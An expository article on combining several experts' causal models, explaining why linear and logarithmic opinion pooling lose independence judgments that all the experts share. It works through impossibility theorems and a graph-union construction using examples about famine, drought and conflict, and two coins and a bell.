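# Combining experts' causal models: why pooled probabilities lose shared independence judgments, and what can be done instead

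## What is an expert's causal model, and what does it mean to combine several?

An expert's causal model describes which factors in a system affect which others, and how strongly. Decision makers usually consult several experts, who usually disagree, so someone has to combine the experts' models into one or find a way to decide without a single model. Statisticians have worked for decades on the narrower problem of combining several people's probabilities, but far fewer people have worked on combining the causal beliefs behind those probabilities.

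*Aggregating Causal Judgments* (Bradley, Dietrich and List, 2014) gives an example that contains most of the difficulties. An aid agency planning famine relief for a region asks three experts about the risk. All three name the same variables: rainfall (R), crop yield (Y), political conflict (C) and famine (F). They agree that rainfall is the main influence on crop yield and that poor crops lead to famine, but they disagree about conflict. Expert 1 thinks that conflict causes famine directly. Expert 2 thinks that it does so only by disrupting farming, which lowers yields. Expert 3 accepts both routes, because fighting disrupts the distribution of food as well as its production.

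### Graphs and probability tables

Each of these opinions corresponds to a causal graph, or directed acyclic graph (DAG), which is a set of variables joined by arrows from direct cause to effect, with no path of arrows leading back to its start. All three experts draw R → Y and Y → F. Expert 1 adds C → F, Expert 2 adds C → Y, and Expert 3 adds both. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it, and its descendants are the variables reachable from it by following arrows forward. Because loops are not allowed, an expert who thinks that conflict causes famine and that famine worsens conflict cannot draw both arrows unless she uses separate variables for each year.

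The expert quantifies the graph by giving each variable a probability table, which lists how likely its values are under every combination of its parents' values. For example, Expert 2's table for crop yield gives the probability of a poor harvest under drought with conflict, drought with peace, good rain with conflict, and good rain with peace. The graph and its tables together are called a Bayesian network. Multiplying the tables gives the joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of values of all the variables.

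The product works for the following reason. Anyone can write any joint distribution over these four variables as Pr(R) × Pr(C | R) × Pr(Y | R, C) × Pr(F | R, C, Y), where the bar means "given". An expert who has drawn a graph may strike out of each factor everything that is not a parent. What remains is this:

- Expert 1: Pr(R) × Pr(C) × Pr(Y | R) × Pr(F | Y, C)
- Expert 2: Pr(R) × Pr(C) × Pr(Y | R, C) × Pr(F | Y)
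- Expert 3: Pr(R) × Pr(C) × Pr(Y | R, C) × Pr(F | Y, C)

If each variable has two values, there are sixteen combinations, and specifying the joint distribution directly takes fifteen numbers. Some of these are very hard to judge, such as the probability of high rainfall together with low yield, low conflict and high famine. Experts 1 and 2 need only eight numbers each and Expert 3 needs ten, all of them easier to judge. The difference grows quickly with the number of variables. In *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, Pennock and Wellman (1999) say that a full joint distribution over m yes-or-no events takes around 2^m numbers, while a network in which no event has more than q parents takes about m × 2^q. With twenty events and at most three parents each, that is roughly a million numbers against 160.

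Non-parents can be struck out because of the Markov condition, under which a variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. Two variables are independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one does not change the probability of the other. In Expert 2's graph, the only parent of famine is crop yield, so an agency that already knows the crop yield should not revise its estimate of famine on hearing about rain or fighting. An expert therefore makes many of her claims by leaving arrows out.

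Although the three famine experts disagree, they share some independence judgments. Rainfall and conflict have no parents in any of the three graphs, so all three experts hold that the two are independent. All three also hold that rainfall gives no further information about famine once yield and conflict are both known. Merging their probabilities carelessly tends to lose such agreements.

The Markov condition is an assumption about the world, and it can fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) lists several ways this can happen, including when the modeller leaves out a common cause of two variables in the graph or measures one too coarsely. If she records a common cause only as high or low, its effects may stay correlated even after she takes it into account. The condition also implies only independencies and never guarantees a dependence. A cause can affect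 a variable along two routes whose effects exactly cancel, so an expert's probabilities may contain an independence that her graph doesn't imply.

### Chains, forks and colliders

Three small patterns are enough to work out which independencies a graph implies. In a chain, such as R → Y → F in Expert 2's graph, the two ends are normally correlated but become independent given the middle variable. In a fork, one cause has two effects. The Encyclopedia's example is Cheryl, who sometimes has a potassium deficiency that makes her eat bananas and gives her migraines. Her banana eating and her migraines are correlated, but they are independent given her potassium level.

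A collider is a variable with arrows coming in from two others that are not joined to each other, like yield in R → Y ← C. It behaves the opposite way, so rainfall and conflict start out independent and become dependent once the harvest is known. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the harvest fails if and only if there is drought or war. Someone who learns that the harvest failed and the rains were good can then be certain that there is a war.

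Suppose the agency knows the crop yield but has no news about conflict. According to Experts 1 and 2, knowing the rainfall as well would not help it predict famine. According to Expert 3 it would, because good rain with a poor crop suggests conflict, and conflict also causes famine by a route other than yield. Experts 1 and 3 disagree about this even though Expert 3's model differs from Expert 1's only by an arrow from conflict to yield.

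Chains and forks imply the same independencies. In the chain X → Y → Z, the same chain reversed, and the fork X ← Y → Z, X and Z are dependent but become independent given Y. Of the arrangements in which Y links the other two, only the collider implies different independencies. So even someone who knew the probabilities perfectly could not always tell which way the arrows run. Bradley and colleagues point out that experts may therefore all accept the same conditional independence while disagreeing about the causes, and that this disagreement can't be detected from their probabilities alone. One expert may think that X causes Z through Y, and another that Z causes X through Y.

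### Observing and intervening

The direction of the arrows matters most to someone who plans to intervene. Someone who observes a variable learns its value while the system runs as usual, whereas someone who intervenes sets the value from outside, which cuts the arrows into that variable. To calculate the effect of an intervention, one deletes the variable's table, fixes its value, and leaves every other table unchanged.

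In the example, Cheryl has the deficiency on 20% of days. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9; on other days each probability is 0.1. A friend who sees her eat a banana should put the chance of a migraine at about 0.65. If the friend sees that she doesn't eat one, the chance is about 0.12. But if the friend tosses a coin to decide whether she eats a banana, the chance of a migraine is 0.26 either way, the same as her overall rate.

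If the agency in the famine case could guarantee a normal harvest by some outside means, that would cut every arrow into crop yield. In Expert 2's model, conflict would then have no bearing on famine, so the agency would need to do nothing more. In the models of Experts 1 and 3, fighting could still keep food from reaching people, so the agency would also have to protect its convoys. In Expert 3's model, a poor harvest is also partly a sign of conflict, so observing one raises the probability of famine more than causing one would.

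Some modellers use a DAG's arrows only to record independencies, and such a graph can't be used to answer the agency's question about harvests. *What Is a Causal Graph?* (Dawid, 2024) surveys the ways people use these graphs for causal problems and suggests that the cleanest is to add separate nodes for interventions. Because usage varies, anyone who combines graphs should first ask what each expert meant by an arrow.

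### Two ways of pooling probabilities

The usual methods for merging experts' probabilities take no notice of arrows. The linear pool is a weighted arithmetic average. For any event X,

Pr(X) = w₁Pr₁(X) + … + wₙPrₙ(X),

where Pr₁ to Prₙ are the experts' probabilities and the weights are non-negative and add up to one. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, use three epidemiologists who put the chance that polio will be gone by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. Equal weights give 50%. If the third works on something other than polio and gets a weight of one fifth, with two fifths for each of the others, the answer is 46%.

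The logarithmic pool, also called geometric pooling, is a weighted geometric average. It starts from full combinations of values, such as drought with poor crops, peace and famine. For each combination ω,

Pr(ω) = Pr₁(ω)^w₁ × … × Prₙ(ω)^wₙ ÷ K,

where K is the sum of the same product over all combinations. The division is necessary because geometric averages of probabilities need not add up to one. With equal weights, the three epidemiologists' geometric averages are 0.438 for eradication and 0.458 against it, a total of 0.896. Dividing by that total gives about 0.49 for eradication.

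Both pools have advantages. Under the linear pool, the group's probability of famine depends only on the experts' probabilities of famine. *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2023) restates a classic theorem that, if there are enough events, any rule with this property must be a linear pool if it also gives zero probability to whatever all the experts rule out. Averages also stay coherent where majority votes can be inconsistent. Suppose that one member of a three-person panel accepts two claims, and the other two members each accept a different one of them. A majority then accepts each claim but rejects their conjunction, which is a contradiction. If the members' verdicts are instead treated as probabilities of one and zero, the averages are 2/3 for each claim and 1/3 for the conjunction, which are coherent.

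One drawback of the linear pool is that an expert's weight cannot vary from event to event. Bradley and colleagues object that an agency using it cannot give the climatologist more weight on rain and the political scientist more weight on conflict.

The logarithmic pool, also called geometric, handles new evidence better. If news arrives that the rains have failed, the agency gets the same result whether the experts update before it pools their probabilities or it pools first and then updates. Dietrich and List, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, find that linear pooling may be justified on procedural grounds but not on epistemic ones, whereas geometric pooling can have an epistemic justification. A drawback of geometric pooling is that the result depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine two forecasters who both give "no rain" a probability of one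 half and disagree only about whether any rain would be heavy or light. Pooling over rain and no rain leaves "no rain" at one half, but pooling over heavy rain, light rain and no rain raises it slightly above one half, although neither forecaster thinks it is that likely.

### What the experts can disagree about

Experts may disagree only about probabilities, as when two experts agree that drought and conflict are independent causes of famine but differ over how likely a drought is. They may also disagree about the arrows, as the three famine experts do. Disagreements about arrows matter even when the probabilities are close, because they change the predicted effects of an intervention.

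Experts may also include different variables in their models, which can make it hard to tell whether they disagree at all. Suppose a fourth expert adds food prices and thinks that conflict causes famine only by raising them. Her graph has no arrow from conflict to famine and Expert 1's has one, yet both may be right, because an arrow marks a cause as direct only relative to the variables in the model. Leaving out a variable can also make a model wrong about the variables it does contain. An expert who never thought of conflict would draw R → Y → F and conclude that rainfall is irrelevant to famine once the harvest is known, which is false if Expert 3 is right. The standard theory of pooling avoids these problems by assuming that everyone has opinions about the same propositions. Elkin and Pettigrew drop that assumption only near the end of their survey.

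### Pooling at once or in two stages

One way to combine the models is to pool the experts' joint distributions and accept whatever dependencies result, which Bradley and colleagues call one-stage aggregation. The agency may have no other choice if the experts have given probabilities without explaining their causal reasoning. But averaging usually destroys an independence that every expert accepts, and the probabilities don't show why anyone accepted it.

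In two-stage aggregation, the agency first combines the experts' graphs into a consensus graph. Then, for each variable, it merges the experts' probabilities conditional on that variable's parents in the consensus graph. The resulting distribution satisfies the Markov condition for the consensus graph by construction. The agency can also weight the experts differently for each variable, for example by giving the climatologist most of the weight on rainfall.

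Pennock and Wellman found the same split between disciplines. Statisticians and decision scientists had mostly combined joint distributions, while artificial intelligence researchers of the 1990s preferred to combine graphs. Starting with the graphs has its own problems. A majority vote on each arrow can produce a loop that no expert drew. In the famine case, the vote produces no loop and returns Expert 3's graph, but Expert 1 must then supply the probability of a poor harvest in wartime for a table that treats war as a cause of poor harvests, though he does not believe it is one.

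## Why does averaging probabilities break an independence that every expert accepts?

Pennock and Wellman show the effect with two experts, here called Ana and Ben, and two events, here called drought and conflict. Ana gives each event a probability of 0.5, while Ben gives drought 0.8 and conflict 0.6. Both think the events are independent, so each multiplies to get the probability of any combination.

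| | Ana | Ben | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drought and conflict | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.365 |
| Drought, no conflict | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.285 |
| Conflict, no drought | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.185 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.165 |

The group's average probability is 0.65 for drought and 0.55 for conflict. If the two were independent in the averaged distribution, the probability of both would be 0.65 × 0.55 = 0.3575, but it is 0.365. In that distribution, the probability of conflict is about 0.56 if there is a drought and 0.53 if there isn't. Drought is therefore weak evidence of conflict in the averaged distribution, even though Ana and Ben both deny that it has any bearing on conflict.

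This happens because an equal average is what someone would believe if she thought that either Ana or Ben had the right probabilities, with a 50% chance of each. Ben considers drought more likely than Ana does, so news of a drought raises the chance that he is right to about 62%. He also considers conflict more likely, so the probability of conflict rises too. The question of who is right thus links drought and conflict like the common cause in a fork.

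Pennock and Wellman note that Yule recognised in 1903 that averaging two distributions can hide an independence they share. For the same reason, if two traits are unrelated within each of two towns but both are more common in one of them, they will be correlated in the towns' merged records. Bradley and colleagues cite a similar observation by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines that several distributions may each fit the same causal graph while their average does not.

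### How large the dependence is

Suppose that expert i has weight wᵢ and gives two events the probabilities xᵢ and yᵢ. All the experts think the events independent, so each gives both together xᵢyᵢ. If x̄ and ȳ are the weighted averages, the linear pool misses independence by

Σ wᵢxᵢyᵢ − x̄ȳ = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ).

The right-hand side is the weighted covariance of the experts' probabilities. It is positive when experts who give one event an above-average probability tend to do the same for the other. For two experts with weights w and 1 − w, it simplifies to

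w(1 − w)(x₁ − x₂)(y₁ − y₂).

For Ana and Ben this is 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.3) × (−0.1) = 0.0075, exactly the difference between 0.365 and 0.3575.

With two experts, then, averaging preserves independence only if one expert has all the weight or they agree on the probability of at least one of the events. Bradley and colleagues reach the same conclusion for equal weights. The error is small when the experts nearly agree, but can become large. Suppose one expert gives drought and conflict a probability of 0.2 each, and the other gives them 0.8 each. Their average probability that both happen is 0.34, but independence would require 0.25. Learning of a drought would raise the group's probability of conflict from 0.5 to 0.68, although neither expert would change her own.

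With three or more experts, the terms in the covariance can cancel by chance. If three equally weighted experts give drought probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and conflict probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3, the covariance is zero and the average keeps the independence. But an agency that chooses a pooling rule before it hears from its experts can't count on this cancellation.

Conditional independence fails in the same way. Suppose all the experts think X and Y are independent given Z. The linear pool given Z is still a weighted average of the experts' distributions given Z, but each expert's weight is multiplied by the probability she gave to Z, and the weights are then rescaled. The covariance formula applies with these new weights. Pennock and Wellman conclude that a network for the linear pool would generally need an arrow between every pair of variables. For the four yes-or-no variables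 of the famine case, that again means fifteen numbers instead of eight or ten.

### Why the linear pool is hard to give up

An agency that dislikes this result and switches to a nonlinear rule would have to give up event-wise independence or zero preservation, because a classic theorem restated by Dietrich and List shows that only linear pools have both. Event-wise independence means that the group's probability of an event depends only on the experts' probabilities of that event. Zero preservation means that the group gives zero probability to any event that all the experts rule out.

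Event-wise independence is a property of a pooling rule. It means that an agency pooling the experts' probabilities of famine can ignore what they think about rain. Probabilistic independence, despite the similar name, is a relation between events in one person's distribution. Almost every linear pool fails to preserve it, even though all linear pools have event-wise independence.

Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, give several reasons for wanting event-wise independence. One, which they trace to Condorcet, is that a group's view on an issue should depend only on its members' views on that issue. Pooling issue by issue also takes less information and computation, and it prevents some kinds of manipulation, because a chairman cannot change the group's probability of famine by adding or removing other questions. They credit McConway with showing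 that event-wise independence is equivalent to the marginalization property, under which the agency gets the same probability of famine whether it pools the experts' full distributions or only their probabilities of famine.

The theorem about linear pools goes back to Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981), and *Arithmetic Probability Pooling* (Wagner, 2014) gives a short proof. The theorem assumes that there are at least three states, where a state is a full combination of values, and that the group's probability of each state is some function of the experts' probabilities of that state.

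Let X be the list of the experts' probabilities for state 1 and Y the list for state 2, and let every expert put the rest of her probability on state 3. The group's probabilities must add up to one, so

f₁(X) + f₂(Y) + f₃(1 − X − Y) = 1.

Now suppose that every expert moves all her probability from state 1 to state 2. By zero preservation, the group gives state 1 nothing, so

f₂(X + Y) + f₃(1 − X − Y) = 1.

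Comparing the two lines gives f₂(X + Y) = f₁(X) + f₂(Y). Setting Y to zero shows that f₁ and f₂ are the same function. The same argument works for any two states, so a single function f applies to all of them and satisfies f(X + Y) = f(X) + f(Y). The only nonnegative functions that satisfy this equation are weighted sums, and the weights must add up to one because the probabilities do.

The argument holds only when there are at least three states. If the only question is whether polio will be gone by 2030, there are two states, and even the logarithmic pool satisfies both conditions, because an expert's probability for one state determines her probability for the other.

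Giving up zero preservation gains the agency little. Genest (1984), in *Pooling operators with the marginalization property*, showed that a rule with that property must then have the form

Σ wᵢPrᵢ + (1 − Σ wᵢ)Q,

where Q is a distribution fixed in advance, whatever the experts think. This is a linear pool with an extra participant who never changes his mind. Wagner points out that some of the weights can even be negative. With three states, for example, the group could give each state a probability of (1 − p)/2, where p is one particular expert's probability for it, and so favour whatever that expert doubts. He also reports a result for experts and groups that use only a finite set of probabilities, such as whole percentages. Provided the set is closed under taking complements and under adding values whose sum doesn't exceed one, no average survives: with three or more states, any rule that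 works state by state must either copy one expert or always return the same distribution.

Event-wise independence is less convincing for compound events. Dietrich and List say it would be implausible to set the probability of "a blizzard or an interest-rate increase" without looking at the experts' probabilities for each event. This objection applies to Ana and Ben. They got 0.25 and 0.48 for drought with conflict by multiplying, and their belief in independence justified the multiplication. A rule with event-wise independence takes in only 0.25 and 0.48, so it must return the same answer for any two experts who report those numbers, including two who think drought causes conflict.

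*Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) also denies that the marginalization property is a merit, because it wastes information. In its example, a man consults two professors about President Nixon and also asks them whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. He does not care about the answer, but he will disregard a professor who gives the idea any positive probability. If he uses a linear pool with fixed weights and looks only at the propositions that interest him, he cannot use what he learned about the professors.

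### Theorems on preserving independence

Independence preservation is the requirement that an independence every expert accepts also holds in the pooled distribution. The theorems about it differ in which pooling rules and which independencies they cover.

The earliest of these results concern linear pools. In 1977, Robert Laddaga objected that averaging can destroy shared independence, which he considered a damning defect. Lehrer and Wagner (1983) replied in *Probability amalgamation and the independence issue* that the defect is not peculiar to averaging. They showed that if a rule has event-wise independence, always respects shared independence judgments, and meets a further condition that they and Laddaga both wanted, it must be dictatorial, meaning that it always adopts the same expert's probabilities, whatever the others think.

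With zero preservation as the further condition, the proof takes two steps. First, the rule must be a linear pool. Second, if the pool isn't dictatorial, some expert has a weight w strictly between zero and one. If that expert holds Ben's opinions and everyone else holds Ana's, the covariance is w(1 − w) × 0.03. This is greater than zero, so the pool loses an independence that every expert accepted. Pennock and Wellman add that Wagner and Genest each published a proof in 1984, and that all these proofs work even with only four states, one for each combination of two events.

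This argument does not apply to the logarithmic pool, because the divisor K makes its probability for one state depend on the experts' probabilities for all the others. In 1987, Christian Genest and Carl Wagner extended the impossibility to any rule that scores each state with the same formula, using only the experts' probabilities for that state, and then divides the scores by their total. Pennock and Wellman call this property proportional dependence on states, and they say that the linear pool, the logarithmic pool and most other proposed rules have it. If there are at least five states, the only rules of this type that preserve every shared independence are dictatorial.

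The need for a fifth state comes from the way the proof works. Drought and conflict are independent exactly when

Pr(both) × Pr(neither) = Pr(drought only) × Pr(conflict only).

Rescaling divides both sides by the same amount, so the scores must satisfy this equation too. The fifth state lets us split "neither" into two states, one with locusts and one without. Each expert can shift probability between these two states and still consider drought and conflict independent. The scores for the other three combinations stay the same, so the two scores for "neither" must keep the same total. It follows that each score is a weighted sum of the experts' probabilities plus a constant. Genest and Wagner then eliminate every rule of that form except the dictatorial ones.

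The logarithmic pool fails this test. Suppose two equally weighted experts each give "neither" a probability of 0.2. If both split it evenly, the scores are 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 0.2. If one expert instead splits it into 0.19 and 0.01 while the other still splits it evenly, the scores are about 0.138 and 0.032, for a total of about 0.17. The pool can't keep drought and conflict independent in both cases. With only four states, no expert can split "neither" this way, and more rules preserve independence, including the logarithmic pool.

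### Counting only the events in the model

The requirement in the Genest-Wagner theorem might seem too strong, since it covers every independence between any two sets of states. Pennock and Wellman give the example of seven events, A₁ to A₇, where the experts happen to agree that "A₃ without A₇" is independent of "A₄ without A₂, or else A₇". A modeller has little use for that fact, and a Bayesian network couldn't represent it. Pennock and Wellman therefore consider a weaker requirement, that the pool preserve only the independencies between pairs of events the modeller named, such as drought and conflict.

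Even this is too much to ask. Their Proposition 1 shows that no rule can meet the weaker requirement together with three other conditions:

- Proportional dependence on states.
- Unanimity, which means that if all the experts have the same distribution, the group adopts it.
- Nondictatorship, which means that the group does not simply copy the same expert every time.

The proof reuses the argument about locusts, which needs only drought, conflict and one other event. Each score must again be a weighted sum plus a constant. Unanimity then makes the constant zero, because any other constant would change a distribution that all the experts agreed on. That leaves the linear pool, which breaks the independence that Ana and Ben both accept. The model must contain at least three events, because with only two the logarithmic pool would meet every condition.

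Genest and Wagner did not need to assume unanimity, but it is necessary here. Without it, the agency could use a constant uniform pool, which gives every state the same probability whatever the experts believe. With three yes-or-no events there are eight states, so each gets 1/8. Each event in the model then has a probability of 1/2, and any two have a probability of 1/4 of occurring together. The events are all independent, so the pool preserves any independence between them that the experts share. The pool also has no dictator, because no expert influences it.

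The constant uniform pool doesn't contradict the Genest-Wagner theorem, because it fails to preserve independence between some less natural events. For example, an event E might contain three of the eight states and an event F four, with one state in common. An expert who gives each of their four combinations a probability of 1/4 considers E and F independent. The uniform pool gives E and F together a probability of 1/8, but independence would require 3/8 × 4/8, or 3/16.

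Pennock and Wellman also trace the problem to independencies that at least one expert expects to disappear on learning about other events. For example, drought and conflict become dependent once someone knows that the harvest failed. Even a rule that has to preserve only these independencies cannot also satisfy the other conditions. If two events are independent whatever else one learns, the logarithmic pool keeps them independent.

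### Rules that escape, and their costs

A simple way to keep drought and conflict independent is to average the experts' probabilities for each event separately and then multiply the averages. For Ana and Ben, the averages are 0.65 and 0.55, and their product is 0.3575. But the agency gives up event-wise independence and no longer scores each state from the experts' probabilities for that state alone. Suppose two other experts regard conflict as certain and give drought probabilities of 0.25 and 0.48. Their probabilities for drought with conflict are then also 0.25 and 0.48, the same as Ana's and Ben's, but the method returns 0.365. The agency also has to know that its experts consider the events independent, which it can learn more easily from their causal graphs than from a few probabilities. Bradley and colleagues respond to the impossibility results by combining the graphs first, while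 Genest and Wagner concluded that the requirement to preserve independence should be given up.

An agency could also accept the logarithmic pool and the independencies it does preserve. But this pool lacks the marginalization property, as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes and the case of the two rain forecasters showed.

The linear pool keeps the marginalization property, but its result depends on whether new evidence arrives before or after the averaging. If the agency averages Ana's and Ben's distributions and then learns of a drought, the probability of conflict is about 0.56. If Ana and Ben learn of the drought first, they keep their probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, and the average is 0.55. Pennock and Wellman cite another of Genest's theorems, which shows that no rule satisfying unanimity and nondictatorship can both have the marginalization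 property and give the same result in either order.

Another option is to give up on finding a rule that works for every possible set of opinions. Wagner (2009), in *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation*, finds that when experts deserve equal weight and the group uses some kind of average, it cannot preserve independence in all cases, with a few exceptions. He proposes that the group pool only the opinions its members actually hold, and he describes ways to preserve the common kinds of independence that matter epistemically. The group then has to decide which kinds those are.

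The group might also ask for fewer probabilities. The theorems assume that it wants a probability for every combination of events, and Dietrich and List observe that real committees seldom do. They show that some smaller sets of questions allow non-linear rules with event-wise independence, and they say that the questions the group asks determine whether the conflict with probabilistic independence remains. An agency that wanted only the probability of drought and the probability of conflict could average each without contradicting anyone's view that the two are independent. But a relief agency usually needs the probability that both will happen, because famine is most likely then.

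Finally, the group may keep more than one distribution. In *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, Elkin and Wheeler argue that no standard Bayesian method for resolving peer disagreement preserves all the peers' shared judgments that one thing is irrelevant to another, and they use imprecise probabilities instead. Ana and Ben could then keep both their distributions, and drought and conflict would be independent in each. But the agency would have two probabilities for drought with conflict, 0.25 and 0.48, and no rule yet for choosing between them.

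## Which shared independencies does geometric pooling keep?

Geometric pooling generally keeps some shared independencies but not all. Pennock and Wellman prove that it maintains every "Markov" independence on which the experts agree, while Dietrich and List say that all geometric pools except dictatorial ones fail to preserve independence. Both are right, because they consider different sets of independencies. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022), which checks ten pooling rules against twelve axioms, lists independence preservation and factorization preservation as separate requirements. Geometric pooling fails the first, which covers any two events. It meets the second, weaker requirement, which says that if every expert's joint distribution splits into two factors in the same way, the pooled distribution must split in that way too.

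### Independencies that leave no variable out

Suppose that a model contains only X, Y and Z, each of which may stand for several variables, and that every expert thinks X and Y are independent given Z. Each expert's joint distribution is then a product of two factors, one without y and one without x:

Prᵢ(x, y, z) = gᵢ(x, z) × hᵢ(y, z).

For example, gᵢ could be the expert's probability of x given z, and hᵢ her probability of y and z together. Since a power of a product is a product of powers, we can collect the g's and the h's when we take the logarithmic pool:

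Pr(x, y, z) = [g₁(x, z)^w₁ × … × gₙ(x, z)^wₙ] × [h₁(y, z)^w₁ × … × hₙ(y, z)^wₙ] ÷ K.

Once z is known, the relative probabilities of X's values depend only on the g's, which do not contain y. Learning Y therefore doesn't change those probabilities, so geometric pooling keeps the independence. The linear pool adds the experts' distributions instead of multiplying them, and a sum of products usually can't be factored into one part without y and another without x.

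The same argument works when Z is empty. The logarithmic pool of Ana's and Ben's opinions gives drought a probability of 0.667, conflict 0.551, and both together 0.367, which is the product of the other two.

The argument works only if X, Y and Z include every variable in the model. They do in the chain R → Y → F, where rainfall and famine are independent given crop yield and there are no other variables. In a longer chain, A → B → C → D, the experts agree that A and C are independent given B, but this leaves out D. They also agree that A is independent of C and D together given B, which includes all four variables. The pool therefore keeps this second independence, and the first follows from it. The same reasoning applies to forks, trees and any other agreed graph without a collider.

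The logarithmic pool generally keeps only one of the two independence judgments that the three famine experts share. The judgment that rainfall and famine are independent given yield and conflict involves all four variables, so it survives even though the experts draw different graphs. The judgment that rainfall and conflict are independent leaves out yield and famine, and the pool generally loses it.

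### Two coins and a bell

A smaller example shows how pooling destroys such an independence. Someone tosses two fair coins in another room, where a machine may then ring a bell. Carla and Dev agree that the coins are independent. Carla thinks the machine should ring the bell only if both coins land heads, while Dev thinks it should ring the bell unless both land tails. Each allows a 10% chance that the machine does the wrong thing. Both therefore draw a collider, with an arrow from each coin to the bell.

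| Coins | Carla's probability of a ring | Dev's probability of a ring | Logarithmic pool's probability of these coins | Linear pool's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |
| Heads, tails | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| Tails, heads | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| Two tails | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |

With equal weights, the logarithmic pool gives two heads a probability of 0.3125 instead of 0.25. Seeing one coin land heads raises the probability of heads on the other from 0.5 to 0.625, although Carla and Dev both think the coins are independent.

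This happens because geometric averages of probabilities add up to less than one when people disagree. If both coins land heads, the averages for "ring" and "no ring" are 0.9 and 0.1, which add up to one. If the coins differ, each average is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3, and the two add up to 0.6. Each matching pair therefore has a total score of 0.25, and each mixed pair has 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. These scores sum to 0.8, so the pooled probability of each matching pair is 0.25 ÷ 0.8 = 0.3125. The pool shifts probability towards tosses on which Carla and Dev agree about the bell, though their agreement is no evidence about how the coins landed.

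The effect grows as the experts become more certain. If neither allows for a malfunction, then when the coins differ, Carla rules out a ring and Dev rules out silence. The pooled distribution therefore gives every state with differing coins probability zero, so the coins are certain to match.

The linear pool keeps the coins independent here because Carla and Dev both give heads a probability of one half, and their opinions about the bell don't affect the pooled probabilities for the coins. In the earlier example, the linear pool lost independence and the geometric pool kept it, because Ana and Ben disagreed about the two events themselves and their model contained no common effect.

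### Graphs without arrows

A Markov network is a graph in which lines, instead of arrows, join the variables. Each variable is independent of all the others given its neighbours, the variables directly joined to it. The modeller specifies the joint distribution by giving a table of non-negative numbers for each group of variables that are all joined to one another, multiplying the tables, and rescaling the product to sum to 1.

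A Markov network can't represent the independence of a collider's causes. Pennock and Wellman trace this to an axiom called strong union, which Judea Pearl included in his description of Markov networks but not in his description of Bayesian networks. Under this axiom, two independent variables stay independent whatever else one learns. The coins violate it, because hearing the bell makes them dependent. A Markov network for Carla's beliefs must therefore have a line between the coins, so pooling can break their independence without contradicting the network.

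If all the experts accept the same Markov network, the logarithmic pool fits it too. If their networks differ, the pool fits the union, which joins two variables if at least one expert does. Both results assume that no expert gives any combination of values a probability of zero. Each expert's distribution is then a product of tables, each over variables that she has joined to one another. The pool only raises these tables to powers and multiplies them, so it can't link two variables directly unless some expert already did.

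Koliander and colleagues say that several other rules that multiply distributions also preserve factorization. Some of these rules also multiply in a fixed distribution that no expert supplied. For those rules, the argument works only if the fixed distribution factorizes in the same way.

### From the experts' DAGs to one graph

Pennock and Wellman use these facts to build a Bayesian network that can represent the logarithmic pool of experts who have drawn DAGs:

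1. In each expert's graph, join any two parents of the same variable that are not already joined, then drop the directions of the arrows. This gives a Markov network.
2. Take the union of these networks.
3. Triangulate the result, which means adding lines until every loop of four or more variables has a shortcut across it.
4. Turn the lines back into arrows, following the order in which the previous step handled the variables.

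In the famine case, Expert 1's graph gains a line between crop yield and conflict, because both are parents of famine. The graphs of Experts 2 and 3 gain one between rainfall and conflict, because both are parents of yield. The union has five of the six possible lines, all but the one between rainfall and famine. No loop needs an added shortcut. The arrows can be restored to give Expert 3's graph with an extra arrow between rainfall and conflict. Specifying this graph's probabilities takes eleven numbers, compared with ten for Expert 3's graph and fifteen for the full joint distribution.

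That drawback is small, but it can be much larger in bigger models. A variable with ten unjoined parents gains forty-five lines in the first step alone. Triangulation can also join variables that have little to do with each other. Suppose all the experts agree on four independent causes, A, B, C and D, and on four effects: one shared by A and B, one by B and C, one by C and D, and one by D and A. Joining the parents creates a loop of four causes, and the shortcut must then join A to C or B to D, although neither pair shares an effect. The experts' common graph had eight arrows, and the new one has thirteen.

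Pennock and Wellman warn that the final network may grow exponentially even when all the experts start with the same graph, and that disagreement makes the growth worse. The network may still be exponentially smaller than the full joint distribution, and they note that the most popular algorithms for exact calculation triangulate the graph anyway. They do not claim that the resulting graphs are correct or minimal, or that the logarithmic pool is the best rule.

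The new arrows have no causal meaning. In the famine case, the agency could draw the extra arrow from rainfall to conflict or from conflict to rainfall, and all three experts would reject both. It could even start from famine and point every arrow back towards rainfall without changing the distribution. If the agency used this graph to predict the effect of an intervention, the answer would depend on an arbitrary ordering of the variables. It should read the graph only as a record of the pool's independencies and use the experts' own graphs for questions about interventions.

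### Pooling before or after new evidence

The main argument for the logarithmic pool, which does not involve graphs, is that pooling before or after updating on shared evidence gives the same result. Albert Madansky proposed this requirement, known as external Bayesianity, in 1964. Dietrich and List defend it on the grounds that, without it, someone who controls the release of information could influence the group's opinion by choosing when to release it.

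They also give a short proof that the logarithmic pool comes out the same whether the experts update before or after pooling. Let L(ω) be the probability of the evidence in state ω. To update, an expert multiplies her probability for each state by L(ω) and rescales. If the experts update first, the pool multiplies together the terms (Prᵢ(ω) × L(ω))^wᵢ. The weights add up to one, so the powers of L(ω) combine into a single L(ω). After rescaling, the result is the original pool updated on the evidence. With Ana and Ben, the probability of conflict after news of a drought is 0.551 in either order.

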